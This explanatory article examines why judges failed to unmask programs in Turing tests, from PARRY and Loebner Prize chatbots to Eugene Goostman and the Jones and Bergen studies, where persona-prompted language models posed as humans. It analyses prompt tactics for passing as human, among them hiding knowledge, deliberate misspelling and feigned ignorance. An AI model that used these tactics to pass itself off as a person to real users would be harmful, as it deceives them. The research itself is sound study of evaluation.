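Colby based his answer to it on ratings of individual replies. Besides asking which patient was the machine, he and Hilf asked psychiatrists to rate each reply from 0 to 9 on qualities including linguistic noncomprehension (failure to understand what the interviewer said), thought disorder and bizarreness. They collected the ratings for PARRY in a separate mailing to 400 psychiatrists, with about 40 judges for each quality, and the ratings for RANDOM-PARRY in the mailing that also asked judges to identify the machine. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) gives the average ratings, which are rounded here to one decimal place.

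| Quality | Patients compared with PARRY | PARRY | Patients compared with RANDOM-PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic noncomprehension | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Both programs differed from the patients on all three qualities by more than chance would explain. The psychiatrists could see the difference but still did not know which patient was the program. One likely reason is that they disagreed about what the difference meant. If half of them think the more disordered transcript must be the program and half think it must be the sicker human, half will be right, however large the difference is. This is an inference, because Colby and Hilf did not report the psychiatrists' reasons. It fits the behavior of the Dutch listeners, who let a foreign speaker's errors pass but found nearly all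 of them when an experimenter told them to look.

RANDOM-PARRY took in nothing the interviewers typed, so its noncomprehension was total, but psychiatrists rated its noncomprehension at only 2.8 out of 9. They rated its thought disorder at 5.9. Some random replies will have fitted their questions by luck, and a psychiatrist may use "thought disorder" only to describe disconnected speech, not to explain it. Even so, the ratings suggest that the psychiatrists mostly recorded the program's failure to process questions as a symptom.

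PARRY was rated less thought-disordered and less bizarre than its random version, RANDOM-PARRY, but the difference in noncomprehension was small enough to be chance. PARRY's rules for choosing replies made the conversation more orderly without clearly making it seem to understand more. Colby used the thought-disorder ratings to defend those rules against the charge that the replies were canned, comparing PARRY's 3.78 with 5.94 for RANDOM-PARRY and 2.99 for patients. The comparison with RANDOM-PARRY supports his defence, but the figure for patients comes from the judges who rated RANDOM-PARRY. The patients whom judges compared directly with PARRY averaged only 2.29, so the gap between PARRY and those patients was about 1.5 points, not 0.8.

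Psychiatrists rated PARRY on twelve qualities and found it angrier, more mistrustful and more suspicious than the patients, but less deluded (1.5 against 3.1). It somewhat overdid the manner of a paranoid patient but had less of the content. In the sample transcripts that Colby and Hilf printed, the real patient keeps to one story, that the Hell's Angels have a contract out on his life, and adds to it as the psychiatrist asks questions. PARRY talks about people who stare, then a racetrack, then gangsters, and says little about any of them.

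These ratings could also measure progress. Colby reports a later study in which raters scored a new version of PARRY at 5.48 for linguistic comprehension, compared with 5.25 for the older version and 7.42 for the patients. The improvement was small but statistically significant. Asking judges to identify the machine could not have shown this improvement or the remaining gap, because they had been guessing from the start.

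### What kept the judges at chance

The diagnosis is the best-supported explanation, because the interviewers can be heard using it to explain replies that did not fit. It also explains why judges would do no better than chance even with RANDOM-PARRY. Disordered replies are only weak evidence of a machine when a paranoid patient might give them too, like the child's misunderstandings in the earlier probability example.

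Real paranoid patients vary so much that it is hard for a judge to know how often they give such replies. The three patients in this experiment could not have represented that range, but the judges' decisions depended on the range they considered possible. A psychiatrist who has met severely disturbed patients has good reason to accept almost any transcript as human. Such experience cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the computer scientists did no better. They may have had only a general idea that paranoid people talk strangely, but with a transcript as their only evidence, that could have been enough to stop them from telling the program from the patients.

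The format of the experiments was also partly responsible. No judge in any of them could ask questions while knowing that a program was involved, because the interviewers did not know and the readers, who did, could not ask anything. Colby and Hilf accepted that the ideal judges would understand both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves. They added that their 1971 model "would not pass such a stringent test" because of its limits in language and concepts. According to *Validation*, they did not run such a test because it would have taken immense effort and a correct verdict would not have told them which part of the program to improve.

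In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby wrote that a model of a paranoid patient has to be paranoid, a patient and a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it knew too little. A psychiatric interview mostly tests the first two. A few questions about cooking or last night's football would have tested the third and might have exposed PARRY as a program, unless the judge put its poor answers down to the illness as well.

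The experiments do not show how much of the result was due to the diagnosis and how much to the format. To separate the two, Colby and Hilf would have needed judges to compare transcripts of ordinary adults with those of a random program posing as one. The judges would very probably have caught the program, since ordinary adults usually answer the question, but nobody ran this test. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that a diagnosis can excuse incoherence, but does not show how large the effect is.

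Colby did not entirely give up the original criterion. In *Modeling a paranoid mind*, Colby (1981) described a more developed program and again counted it a success at the level of input and output because clinicians could not distinguish it from a patient. The later program may well have deserved more credit than the first, but after RANDOM-PARRY, the fact that clinicians could not distinguish it from a patient was not enough to show that it did.

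### A patient who never answers

In a satirical letter of 1974, Weizenbaum took this way of validating a model to its extreme. He proposed a program that simulated an unresponsive patient by never responding. Even an expert judge could not tell the two apart, whether from a transcript or in a live interview, because if both are certain to stay silent, silence gives the judge no evidence of which is which.

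PARRY was a more serious piece of work than a silent program, which gives researchers no such prediction to test. Colby's group had predicted that PARRY's strong version would seem more paranoid than its weak one, and psychiatrists' ratings could have proved them wrong. Colby also agreed with critics that matching a patient's behaviour does not mean sharing the patient's mental processes, and called the point a truism in artificial intelligence.

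Rating separate qualities would not expose Weizenbaum's silent program either, because the real patient would get the same scores. The method worked on PARRY because the human patients, though ill, nearly always understood the question, so psychiatrists could look for an ability the program lacked. Evaluators cannot use any rating scale to distinguish a system from a person if its persona excuses it from doing anything a person can do.

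## What did characters do for programs in Turing test contests?

Characters gave contest programs a believable excuse for nonsensical replies, and sometimes made the programs more interesting to talk to than their human competitors. Nobody knows how many votes the characters earned, because none of these contests ran the same program with and without its character. The best-documented case is Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society in 2014. Critics said the judges had made allowances because the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian, but it gave its age only once and named its country only twice in the ten conversations that made up its winning score.

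### Whimsy and expertise in 1991

The first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston in November 1991, protected the programs with two rules. The judges had to stick to a single topic with each program or hidden human, and they had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Most topics, such as burgundy wines or dry martinis, suited a cocktail party. Joseph Weintraub's program offered "whimsical conversation" as its topic. Shieber, a referee at the contest, points out in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that this is a style of talking, not a topic.

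Judges could excuse replies that had little to do with the question as part of the program's playful style. Weintraub's program used ELIZA's trick of repeating people's words back to them, often clumsily. When a judge remarked that a poet's whimsy is one thing and most people's is another, the program repeated the whole remark after the words "How do you know". That reply would have made a program that discussed wine look broken, but this one could pass as playful. Shieber adds that when the program happened to produce a suggestive reply, a judge could take it as genuine. The program therefore got full credit for lucky replies and lost little for bad ones. Five of the ten judges placed it among the humans, and it won the $1,500 prize.

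It is hard to say how much the whimsy contributed, because the rules also stopped judges from using tests that might have exposed the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then asking the same question several times, but the rules banned both. The scoring may also have caused some errors. Judges knew that at least two of their partners were human, and after equipment failures exactly two were, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call a program human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced only two of the mistakes. He also noted that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person ranked it above at least one of the real people.

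Shieber named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's simulated patient. Colby entered the 1991 contest with a program that talked about relationship problems, and two judges took it for a human. Another program simulated a seven-year-old. Only one of the ten judges classed it as human, although Shieber asks who could fail to give such a child the benefit of the doubt. The programs differed in more than their characters, but an obvious excuse for ignorance was clearly not enough to convince most judges.

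Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans, was mistaken for a machine by three judges according to Shieber, or two according to Epstein. She had chosen to talk about Shakespeare, and at least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about him. Clay could improvise too. When a judge asked why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", she answered "His brooding" and steered back to Shakespeare. But her topic invited questions with right answers, and a judge who expected computers to be full of facts could count her right answers against her. Typing well could also make a human seem like a machine. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *From the buzzing in Turing's head to machine intelligence contests*, cite a report that some of the 1991 judges rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs at dictation speed without errors.

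### A robot, a castaway and a bad mood

Elbot, a program by Fred Roberts, won the prize in 2008 and fooled three of the 12 judges while joking that it was a robot. According to Gizmodo, when a judge asked how it was going, Elbot complained that it had poured milk instead of oil over its breakfast, which had then rusted. In *Almost Human*, Robson (2008) reports that Roberts hoped the joke would make Elbot warmer and more entertaining than its competitors. The joke could also excuse mechanical replies, since a judge might think they came from a person imitating a robot.

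Elbot also did well at the Royal Society in 2014. One judge asked whether being talked about made it uncomfortable, and it replied, "Humans made you too!" The judge decided that Elbot was human and that the real person was a machine. Warwick and Shah describe Elbot's approach as an attempted double bluff.

*Human-Computer Conversation* describes an Australian program that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the web to call for rescue. Nobody would expect such a girl to follow the news, and her predicament gave her a reason to keep returning to one subject. But in 1997 the program narrowly lost to the more topical CONVERSE, which expressed strong opinions about a couple President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before.

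Suzette won the Loebner Prize in 2010 because a single judge took it for a human. In Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), Suzette's maker says the judge preferred an "irritated/angry/bored" Suzette to a real person who was confusing and vague. A bad mood excuses curt answers and refusals. The maker, however, attributed much of the win to luck in drawing such an unhelpful human.

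Programs rarely did even this well. Shalom Lappin, a judge in 2009, told Language Log that no judge that year had difficulty telling the programs from the people after the first or second turn.

### Silence

Weizenbaum's silent patient was a joke, but programs have since gone silent in real tests and gained from it in the scoring. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the fifth amendment in Turing's imitation game*, print a conversation from the Royal Society in which the program Cleverbot sent only blank messages for five minutes. The judge tried "silence is golden" and "shhh", then marked the partner as "unsure". The judge knew that one of the two partners was a machine and had correctly identified the other as human, which meant that the silent one had to be the machine.

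Warwick and Shah count "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, so it earns the program a point. Cleverbot scored 7 per cent at that event because two of the 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine, though no judge called it human. In one of those two conversations, Cleverbot said nothing.

In the 2008 contest, four of the 12 judges who tested a program called Brother Jerome marked it "unsure". That is 33 per cent, the same score that later made Goostman famous. Warwick and Shah print three of those four conversations, which consist largely of blank lines. One judge noted technical problems and another complained of too little information. Warwick and Shah concede that a strict reading of their rule would make this a pass, but they decline to call it one. They suspect that the silences came from faults rather than tactics.

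A character can make a program's silence look natural. Warwick and Shah imagine a program that plays a middle-aged person who is touchy about age and stops replying the third time the judge asks how old they are. Silence can be excused even without a character, because a broken connection can cut off a human too.

### Why Goostman was a boy from Odessa

Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and their colleagues began work on Goostman around 2001. In The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014), Veselov says that Demchenko first wrote a story about the boy because they wanted someone who felt real and was interesting to talk to. Demchenko comes from Odessa, which Veselov describes as a city with lots of funny people, so they made the program funny too. By this account, they chose Odessa as the boy's home for its humour.

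The makers' reason for the boy's age is closer to what critics suspected: they intended it to excuse ignorance. Owano (2012) quotes Veselov in *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* as saying that 13 is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Smithsonian Magazine also reports him saying that the age makes gaps in the boy's knowledge "perfectly reasonable".

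The character's foreign origin also helped the developers. English is a second language for Veselov and many of the others, so they would have found a native speaker difficult to write. Mistakes in English, whether theirs or the program's, would fit a Ukrainian boy. They also had to decide what such a boy should know. Shah and Warwick report that Demchenko and Veselov worried about topics such as Michael Jackson's trial, and were surprised that people did not ask who the first man in space was.

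### The results of 2008 and 2012

At the 2008 Loebner final, hosted by the University of Reading, Goostman came second to Elbot and convinced one judge, a journalist from *The Times*, that it was human. Shah (2009) explains in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* that the human in that test was a woman who was not a native English speaker. She also lost to Elbot, and judges recognised her as human only when she faced a third program, Ultra Hal. Judges evidently did not make the allowances for her foreign English that critics later thought they had made for Goostman's.

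The journalist later looked at the program's files. Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* quotes his description of a file on the novelist Kurt Vonnegut and a list of plausible things to say about the rapper Eminem. These would help a program imitate a person with tastes, rather than excuse its poor answers.

In June 2012 Goostman won a larger contest at Bletchley Park, with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. It convinced about 29 per cent of the judges that it was human, just short of the organisers' 30 per cent mark. Owano tried the program and struggled to see why even a few judges had thought it was human. She suggested, two years before the Royal Society event, that they had made allowances for a Ukrainian youth's English.

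### The Royal Society tests

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the tests on 6 and 7 June 2014. Thirty judges each met all five programs, one at a time and each time alongside a different human, which made 150 tests, 30 for each program. A test lasted five minutes and the judge talked to both partners at once, so each partner got about two and a half minutes. Goostman sent between four and nine messages in each of the ten conversations that counted in its favour.

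Two of the organisers' instructions to the judges probably helped a program with Goostman's character. The organisers warned them that the hidden humans might include children and non-native English speakers. The warning was fair, since at least one of the humans was a teenager. But a judge who expects some children has less reason to distrust a partner who claims to be a child.

The organisers also asked the humans not to give away their identities or personal information. In a test of another program, JFred, a judge asked a real person's name and the person replied "i dont know". The judge decided this person was a machine and gave the conversation 20 out of 100. Goostman, by contrast, could talk freely about its name, its grandfather and its guinea pig.

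Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine, which gave it the famous score of 33 per cent. Only six of the ten, or 20 per cent of all the judges, called it human. The other four were unsure. If one of those four had said "machine", the published score would have been exactly 30 per cent.

Warwick and Shah call their count strict because it excludes three judges who recognised Goostman but misjudged or were unsure about the human beside it. Including those judges would give 43 per cent. In the verdicts they report, judges called 23 of the 30 people who faced Goostman human, or 77 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Goostman.

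Goostman would probably have had a less impressive result if judges had been forced to choose which partner was human. Three judges rated Goostman more likely to be human than the real person, 20 rated it less likely, and seven gave both partners the same verdict. Splitting those seven evenly gives Goostman a win rate of about 22 per cent, close to the 23 per cent that ELIZA got in the 2026 three-party study. This is only an estimate, since judges who have to choose may look harder for differences.

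### The ten conversations

The table shows what Goostman revealed about its character in each of the ten conversations and what the judge decided about both partners.

| Conversation | What Goostman revealed | Verdict on Goostman | Verdict on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From Odessa in Ukraine | Human, non-native speaker | Machine |
| 2 | A boy of 13 | Human | Human |
| 3 | Nothing | Unsure | Unsure |
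| 4 | A Jewish boy | Human, non-native speaker, teenage girl | Human |
| 5 | From Odessa in Ukraine | Unsure | Human |
| 6 | Nothing | Unsure | Human |
| 7 | Nothing, but joked about being a Rockefeller | Human, native speaker, man | Human |
| 8 | Called Eugene, male, has a guinea pig | Unsure | Machine |
| 9 | Nothing | Human, non-native speaker, man | Human |
| 10 | Nothing, except that it likes talking to girls | Human, non-native speaker, teenage boy | Machine |

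No judge in these conversations learned that Goostman was both 13 and Ukrainian. Warwick and Shah use this against the critics, noting that in most cases the program did not reveal the basis of its character. That is true, but a judge can also infer a character from the way someone writes. Four of the six judges who called Goostman human took it for a non-native speaker, though it had told only one of them where it came from. The other three presumably inferred it from its English. In conversations 9 and 10, for example, it asked, "Where do you came from, by the way?"

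In conversation 9, the judge asked Goostman for its favourite Jim Carrey film, and it answered that Carrey was a robot and that "we must destroy the plans of these talking trash-cans". The judge decided that Goostman was an adult man who was not a native speaker. The judge may have excused the answer because of the foreign English, or may have thought it was a joke. The score sheets do not record judges' reasons.

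The boy's age helped the program less than the critics supposed. Only two judges thought they had met a teenager, and one of those thought it was a girl. Warwick and Shah also observe that the judges did not ask the kind of factual question that some judges use to test a partner's knowledge. Two judges did set small puzzles, one about left hands and one about ice cream sales and drownings, but they gave these to the human. Since hardly anyone tested the program's knowledge, it had little use for an excuse for ignorance, but it did need one for its evasiveness and its English.

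Conversation 7 is the clearest case against the persona explanation. Goostman refused to discuss its weekend, called its future plans a secret and claimed to be a son of Rockefeller who had arrived in a limousine. The judge thought it was an adult man and a native speaker, so the judge can't have excused these answers on the grounds of youth or non-native English.

In six of the ten cases, the judge had already recognised the real person as human. These judges all knew that each pair contained one machine, so they should have concluded that it was Goostman. Instead, four called both partners human and two were unsure about Goostman. The score sheet allowed these answers, so judges could be as lenient as in a two-party test.

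### Did Goostman win by asking questions?

Warwick and Shah explain most of these results differently. They think Goostman kept control by firing questions at the judge or changing the subject, as politicians do in interviews. Veselov confirms that the makers built it to do this when it did not know an answer. In all ten conversations it asked about the judge's job or home, and in nine the judge answered at least one such question. Typing answers about life in Reading or work in a curry stall used up part of the two and a half minutes the judge had to test the program.

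The exception is conversation 2, whose judge was an expert on machines and robotics. Goostman asked where the judge was from and what the judge did for a living, but the judge ignored both questions and kept asking about its weight, gender and age. Goostman refused to give its weight, saying its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information, and said it was a little boy of 13. The judge kept control throughout, although Warwick and Shah write that the judge ignored Goostman at first but eventually gave in and responded. The judge still called it human. If the stated character excused evasive answers anywhere in the ten conversations, it was probably here.

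The steering explanation also lacks a comparison. Warwick and Shah say that Goostman often did worse when the judge dominated the conversation, but they do not give numbers or print the 20 conversations it lost. It probably asked its stock questions in those too, as it did when critics tried it online. To show that the questions worked, the organisers would need to find that judges who answered them were fooled more often than judges who did not.

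A suitable character makes steering more believable, because frequent changes of subject seem more natural from a cheeky boy than from a middle-aged accountant. Warwick and Shah put having a character first on their list of the tactics that helped Goostman, ahead of its stock questions and spelling mistakes. They accept that judges would more easily expose a machine without a character.

They also think that Goostman was better company than some of the humans. In conversation 1, a judge asked the human about her worst memory, and she said she had done badly in some school exams. Meanwhile, Goostman refused to say what it had eaten for breakfast and offered to read the judge's books if they were not too tedious. The judge decided that the woman was definitely a machine. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* quotes Warwick as saying that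 light-hearted, idiosyncratic replies deceived the judges. If so, the character helped Goostman more by being lively than by excusing its failures.

But humour is an unreliable explanation for judges' verdicts. Warwick told Discover that people assume a machine cannot be funny. In *Can machines think?*, he and Shah write that judges tend to associate humour with machines, which they use to explain why the judge in conversation 8 mistook a joking woman for a machine. Both claims could be true, of different judges, but together they can explain almost any verdict after the fact.

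### The critics and the replies

In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, Aaronson asked the program questions that any child could answer. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer about an ant. Aaronson asked whether people really have such a low opinion of 13-year-old boys, since he had known at that age that camels have four legs. One of his readers asked how to add two fractions, and Goostman replied that it was only 13 and still at school, although most 13-year-olds have already learned to do this.

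Another reader typed "Where do you live?" in Ukrainian, and the program could not understand it. A character can give a judge new ways to expose a program, but none of the judges in the ten conversations tried anything like this, even the two who had heard about Odessa.

Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, complain about people who talk to a program online, already knowing what it is, and then announce that it is obviously a program. This is a fair objection to predicting judges' votes from such chats. It does not affect Aaronson's point that a boy's age is a poor excuse for miscounting a camel's legs. His conversation also suggests why the judges' choice of questions mattered so much, since a single question about a camel might have exposed the program.

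Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports Professor Murray Shanahan's view that the 30 per cent figure was only Turing's prediction and that human-level AI would require much longer conversations. It adds that the makers "bent the rules" by creating a 13-year-old Ukrainian, which allowed for limited communication. Shieber's blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) compares Goostman with earlier Loebner programs that imitated people with "built in excuses".

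Veselov gave two answers to the charge that he had gamed the system. He told The Calvert Journal that adults do not know everything either, and that a lot of people make mistakes in English. That is true, but adults know more than children, and he had chosen the boy's age with that in mind. His other answer, that the test is about imitating humans and not about artificial intelligence, is stronger, since no rule required the program to imitate an adult. Aaronson also quotes him as saying that the contest's conditions had made the task simpler and that there was no scientific breakthrough.

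Warwick and Shah reply to Shanahan that the Turing test has never been a test of human-level intelligence. They say a pass shows only that a machine can communicate well enough to fool people for a short time. On that reading, the choice of a child as the character matters much less. But their reply does not fully answer Kurzweil, who saw such a character as a restriction on the conversation. Kurzweil also thought five minutes gave a program a good chance of fooling naive judges. He complained that Goostman lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. Judges who see only four to nine messages have little chance to notice such repetition.

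The organisers later softened their claim. In *Turing's Imitation Game*, Shah (2016) wrote that the view that the result met Turing's first challenge was open to interpretation, because that view relied on one statement in his paper and ignored the text around it. She added that the kinds of machines Turing had envisaged did not yet exist.

### What the other programs suggest

The organisers did not run a version of Goostman without its character, so the closest available comparison is with the other four programs, which met the same 30 judges under the same rules. By the organisers' count, ten judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine, compared with eight for Elbot, six for JFred, four for Ultra Hal and two for Cleverbot. Goostman, which played a foreign child, thus did better than Elbot, which joked about being a robot, by only two judges. With so few judges, that difference could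 easily be due to chance.

Judges also took other programs for foreigners. One judge decided that Ultra Hal was an adult who was not a native English speaker, and another decided the same about JFred, which had made a barely relevant remark to that judge about a guidance counsellor and sexual surrogates. A third judge noticed JFred's American spelling and thought it was an American man. Neither program seems to have posed as a foreigner in these conversations. The judges seem to have come up with the excuse themselves, perhaps because the organisers had told them to expect non-native speakers and the score sheet had a question about this. Judges might have given Goostman some of the same leniency even if its makers had never mentioned Ukraine.

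The transcripts therefore support only a weak form of the persona explanation. Judges called Goostman human in six conversations, and youth or foreign English could have excused its replies in at most five of them: the four in which the judge thought it was a non-native speaker and the one in which it gave its age. In each of these five, its questions, its jokes or a dull human partner could also explain the verdict. To separate these influences, the organisers would have needed a second Goostman that asked the same questions and made the same jokes but claimed to be an English adult.

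## How much of a language model's success in Turing tests comes from its persona?

A large part of a language model's success in Turing tests comes from its persona prompt, the instructions to play a particular character. In a three-party test, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in 73 per cent of rounds with such a prompt and 36 per cent without one. But the prompt also changed how the model wrote and how knowledgeable it seemed, so this gap doesn't show how far judges lowered their standards for the character.

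Jones and Bergen compared the same language model with and without a persona, a comparison that is missing for Goostman. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in a journal in May 2026.

### The same models with and without a character

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta, with two prompts each. The short prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew about internet culture and used slang. Both prompts included information a human witness would have, such as the rules of the game and recent news.

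The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21) and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies (average age 39). Everyone played eight games of up to five minutes, four as the judge and four as the human witness. In their four games as judge, they met GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without it, and either ELIZA or the older GPT-4o without a persona. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

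| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and raised LLaMa's by 18 percentage points. Judges were assigned machines at random, so easier judges or duller human witnesses are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

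The comparison favours the persona in one respect, because Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts on seven models and chose the persona prompt that did best, but deliberately kept the other prompt minimal. They did not test a prompt that told the model to write short, casual messages and not show off, without giving it an age or a temperament. Such a prompt might have closed much of the gap.

Comparing the two groups of judges provides a weak test of whether they made allowances for the persona's youth. A 39-year-old on Prolific might do so, but a 21-year-old undergraduate has little reason to, because the witness is supposed to be a peer. If such allowances explained the gain from the persona, it should have been larger on Prolific. For GPT-4.5, the persona added 33 points on Prolific and 41 among undergraduates. For LLaMa, it added 18 points on Prolific and 19 among undergraduates. These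 differences could be due to chance because there were so few games, and the prompts differed slightly between the groups. Still, the results give no sign that older judges were more lenient towards the character.

The undergraduates were better judges overall than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they also did better with almost every other approach. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, over a fellow student, in more than two-thirds of rounds.

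### Fifteen-minute conversations

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. In 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, LLaMa won 56 per cent of its rounds and ELIZA won 17 per cent. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so they used the newer GPT-5 instead, which won 59 per cent. LLaMa and GPT-5 both used the persona prompt.

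The persona evidently remained convincing when judges had more time. But this test included no model without a persona, so it doesn't show whether the prompt made as much difference after 15 minutes as after five.

The drop from GPT-4.5's 73 per cent to GPT-5's 59 doesn't show that longer conversations expose a persona, because the model changed too. The comparison is fairer for LLaMa, whose win rate on Prolific fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 in the long ones. With about 150 games of each length, that difference could easily be chance.

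### What the prompts asked for

The character in the 2026 study was a subdued 19-year-old who knew little about the world, gave very short replies, used slang and left off full stops. A prompt from Jones and Bergen's first Turing test, code-named Dragon, had many of the same features in more detail. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) prints it in full. The table sorts the prompt's main instructions by how they are likely to help the model.

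| Instruction in the Dragon prompt | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Don't really try to convince the judge; be a little silly | Excuses careless or evasive answers |
| Be bad at maths, know no foreign languages, admit to not knowing much | Hides knowledge and excuses mistakes |
| Never write a full sentence when a word or two will do | Changes style and hides knowledge |
| Type fast, misspell words, use lower case and little punctuation | Changes style |
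| Use current slang very occasionally and dated slang never | Changes style |
| Tease or flatter the judge | Makes the witness more likeable |
| Don't force the personality or overdo the slang | Stops the character from looking like an act |

Only the first line is mainly an excuse. A judge who asks a serious question and gets a joke may assume the witness is a young person who is not taking the game seriously, much as a judge might have done with Goostman. The line about maths can excuse mistakes, since GPT-4 sometimes got sums wrong, but it also stops the model from solving an equation that few people could solve in their heads.

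The instruction to keep replies short is the hardest to classify. Short replies make the text look more like a chat between people and less like an assistant's answer, which improves the imitation. They also give the judge less to examine, because a two-word reply has little room for a factual slip or an unnatural phrase. Goostman's judges had little to examine either. Short replies can therefore fool a judge without making the judge more lenient.

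The lower-case letters and missing punctuation remove signs by which a judge might recognise a language model, but they give the judge no reason to excuse its mistakes. The character's age makes this style more believable but is not necessary, since any adult who types quickly on a phone could write the same way.

Judges sometimes notice the persona. Jones and Bergen report that in the 2024 two-party test, judges often called a witness an AI because it seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or had no personality. Judges gave these reasons for real people as well as for the models. In 2023, judges who mistook a machine for a human often mentioned its slang and informal tone, but they rarely gave this reason when they correctly identified a real person. The model apparently sounded the way judges expected a human in a chatroom to sound, which differed somewhat from how the real people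 sounded.

### From excusing ignorance to hiding knowledge

Goostman needed an excuse for knowing too little, but a modern language model can seem inhuman because it knows too much. A judge who gets good answers on law, chemistry and Finnish grammar within seconds will suspect a machine. In the 2023 test, speaking a language other than English was among the strategies for judges most closely associated with correct verdicts, so the prompt's claim to know no other languages would have been useful there.

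This changes what the judge can infer from a failure. In the earlier example, a misunderstanding was evidence that the witness was a machine. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people and 5 per cent of language models cannot answer an obscure question. The reply "No idea" then multiplies the odds that the witness is human by 12. The witness doesn't need to be young or foreign, because a middle-aged accountant would not know the answer either.

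If a prompt makes the model say "no idea" as often as people do, the judge can no longer use that answer to tell the model from a person. This removes a difference that the judge was right to look for, but it doesn't lower the judge's standard.

Judges' explanations fit this account. In the 2026 study, one judged a witness to be human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know", and another because the witness had made an error. Such verdicts were usually right, so ignorance was still a useful sign that a witness was human. The models had not hidden their knowledge well enough to change that.

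The researchers in the 2024 test delayed GPT-4's messages according to their length so that it would not reply at superhuman speed. One judge was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it "took a while" to Google Addis Ababa. The judge had evidently asked something that called for the Ethiopian capital and read the pause as a person looking it up. The delay made a correct answer, which might have counted against the model, seem human.

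ELIZA benefited from the change in judges' expectations of machines, though no one had tried to exploit it. In 2023, it passed 22 per cent of the time, more often than any version of GPT-3.5, and some judges said it was "too bad" to be a current AI. A judge in 1991 would not have had this reason to excuse its faults, but by 2023 people had used fluent chatbots, and a curt, unhelpful witness no longer resembled their idea of a machine.

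A young character can still help a model play ignorant consistently. Someone who claims to be a history teacher but cannot say when the First World War ended will raise suspicion, whereas a 19-year-old can plausibly know little about many subjects. The character also limits what the model can safely say, since a supposed teenager who answered a legal question like a lawyer would stand out more than an adult who did.

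But most judges hardly tested knowledge. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games of 2026, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked about knowledge or tested reasoning in only 12 per cent, so a persona that excused factual mistakes had fewer chances to help the model. Hiding knowledge could still matter in small talk, where a model without a persona might answer a question about its weekend with a polished paragraph.

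Judges explaining their verdicts most often mentioned linguistic style (27 per cent) and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). This suggests that the models' success came more from better imitation than from personas that excused their mistakes. However, people do not always know what sways them, and some judges could offer only a gut feeling. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, similarly says of the 2023 results that such self-reports can suggest a cause but not establish it.

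### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

Jones and Bergen's two earlier tests show how much results can vary between prompts, though neither included a model without any instructions on how to behave. In 2023, they put 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings on a public website. Volunteers played against these, ELIZA and one another, and the analysis covers 4,730 games. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6 per cent with the worst prompt to 50 per cent with the best, Dragon, while people passed 66 per cent of the time. The 6 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, compared with 855 for Dragon, because the website gave more games to the prompts that were doing well.

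The same character helped a weaker model much less. GPT-3.5 with the Dragon prompt passed in 14 per cent of games, though it played only 28. A model seems to have to be good enough to play the part. If the persona had worked mainly by excusing failures, GPT-3.5 should have gained at least as much as GPT-4, since it had more failures to excuse.

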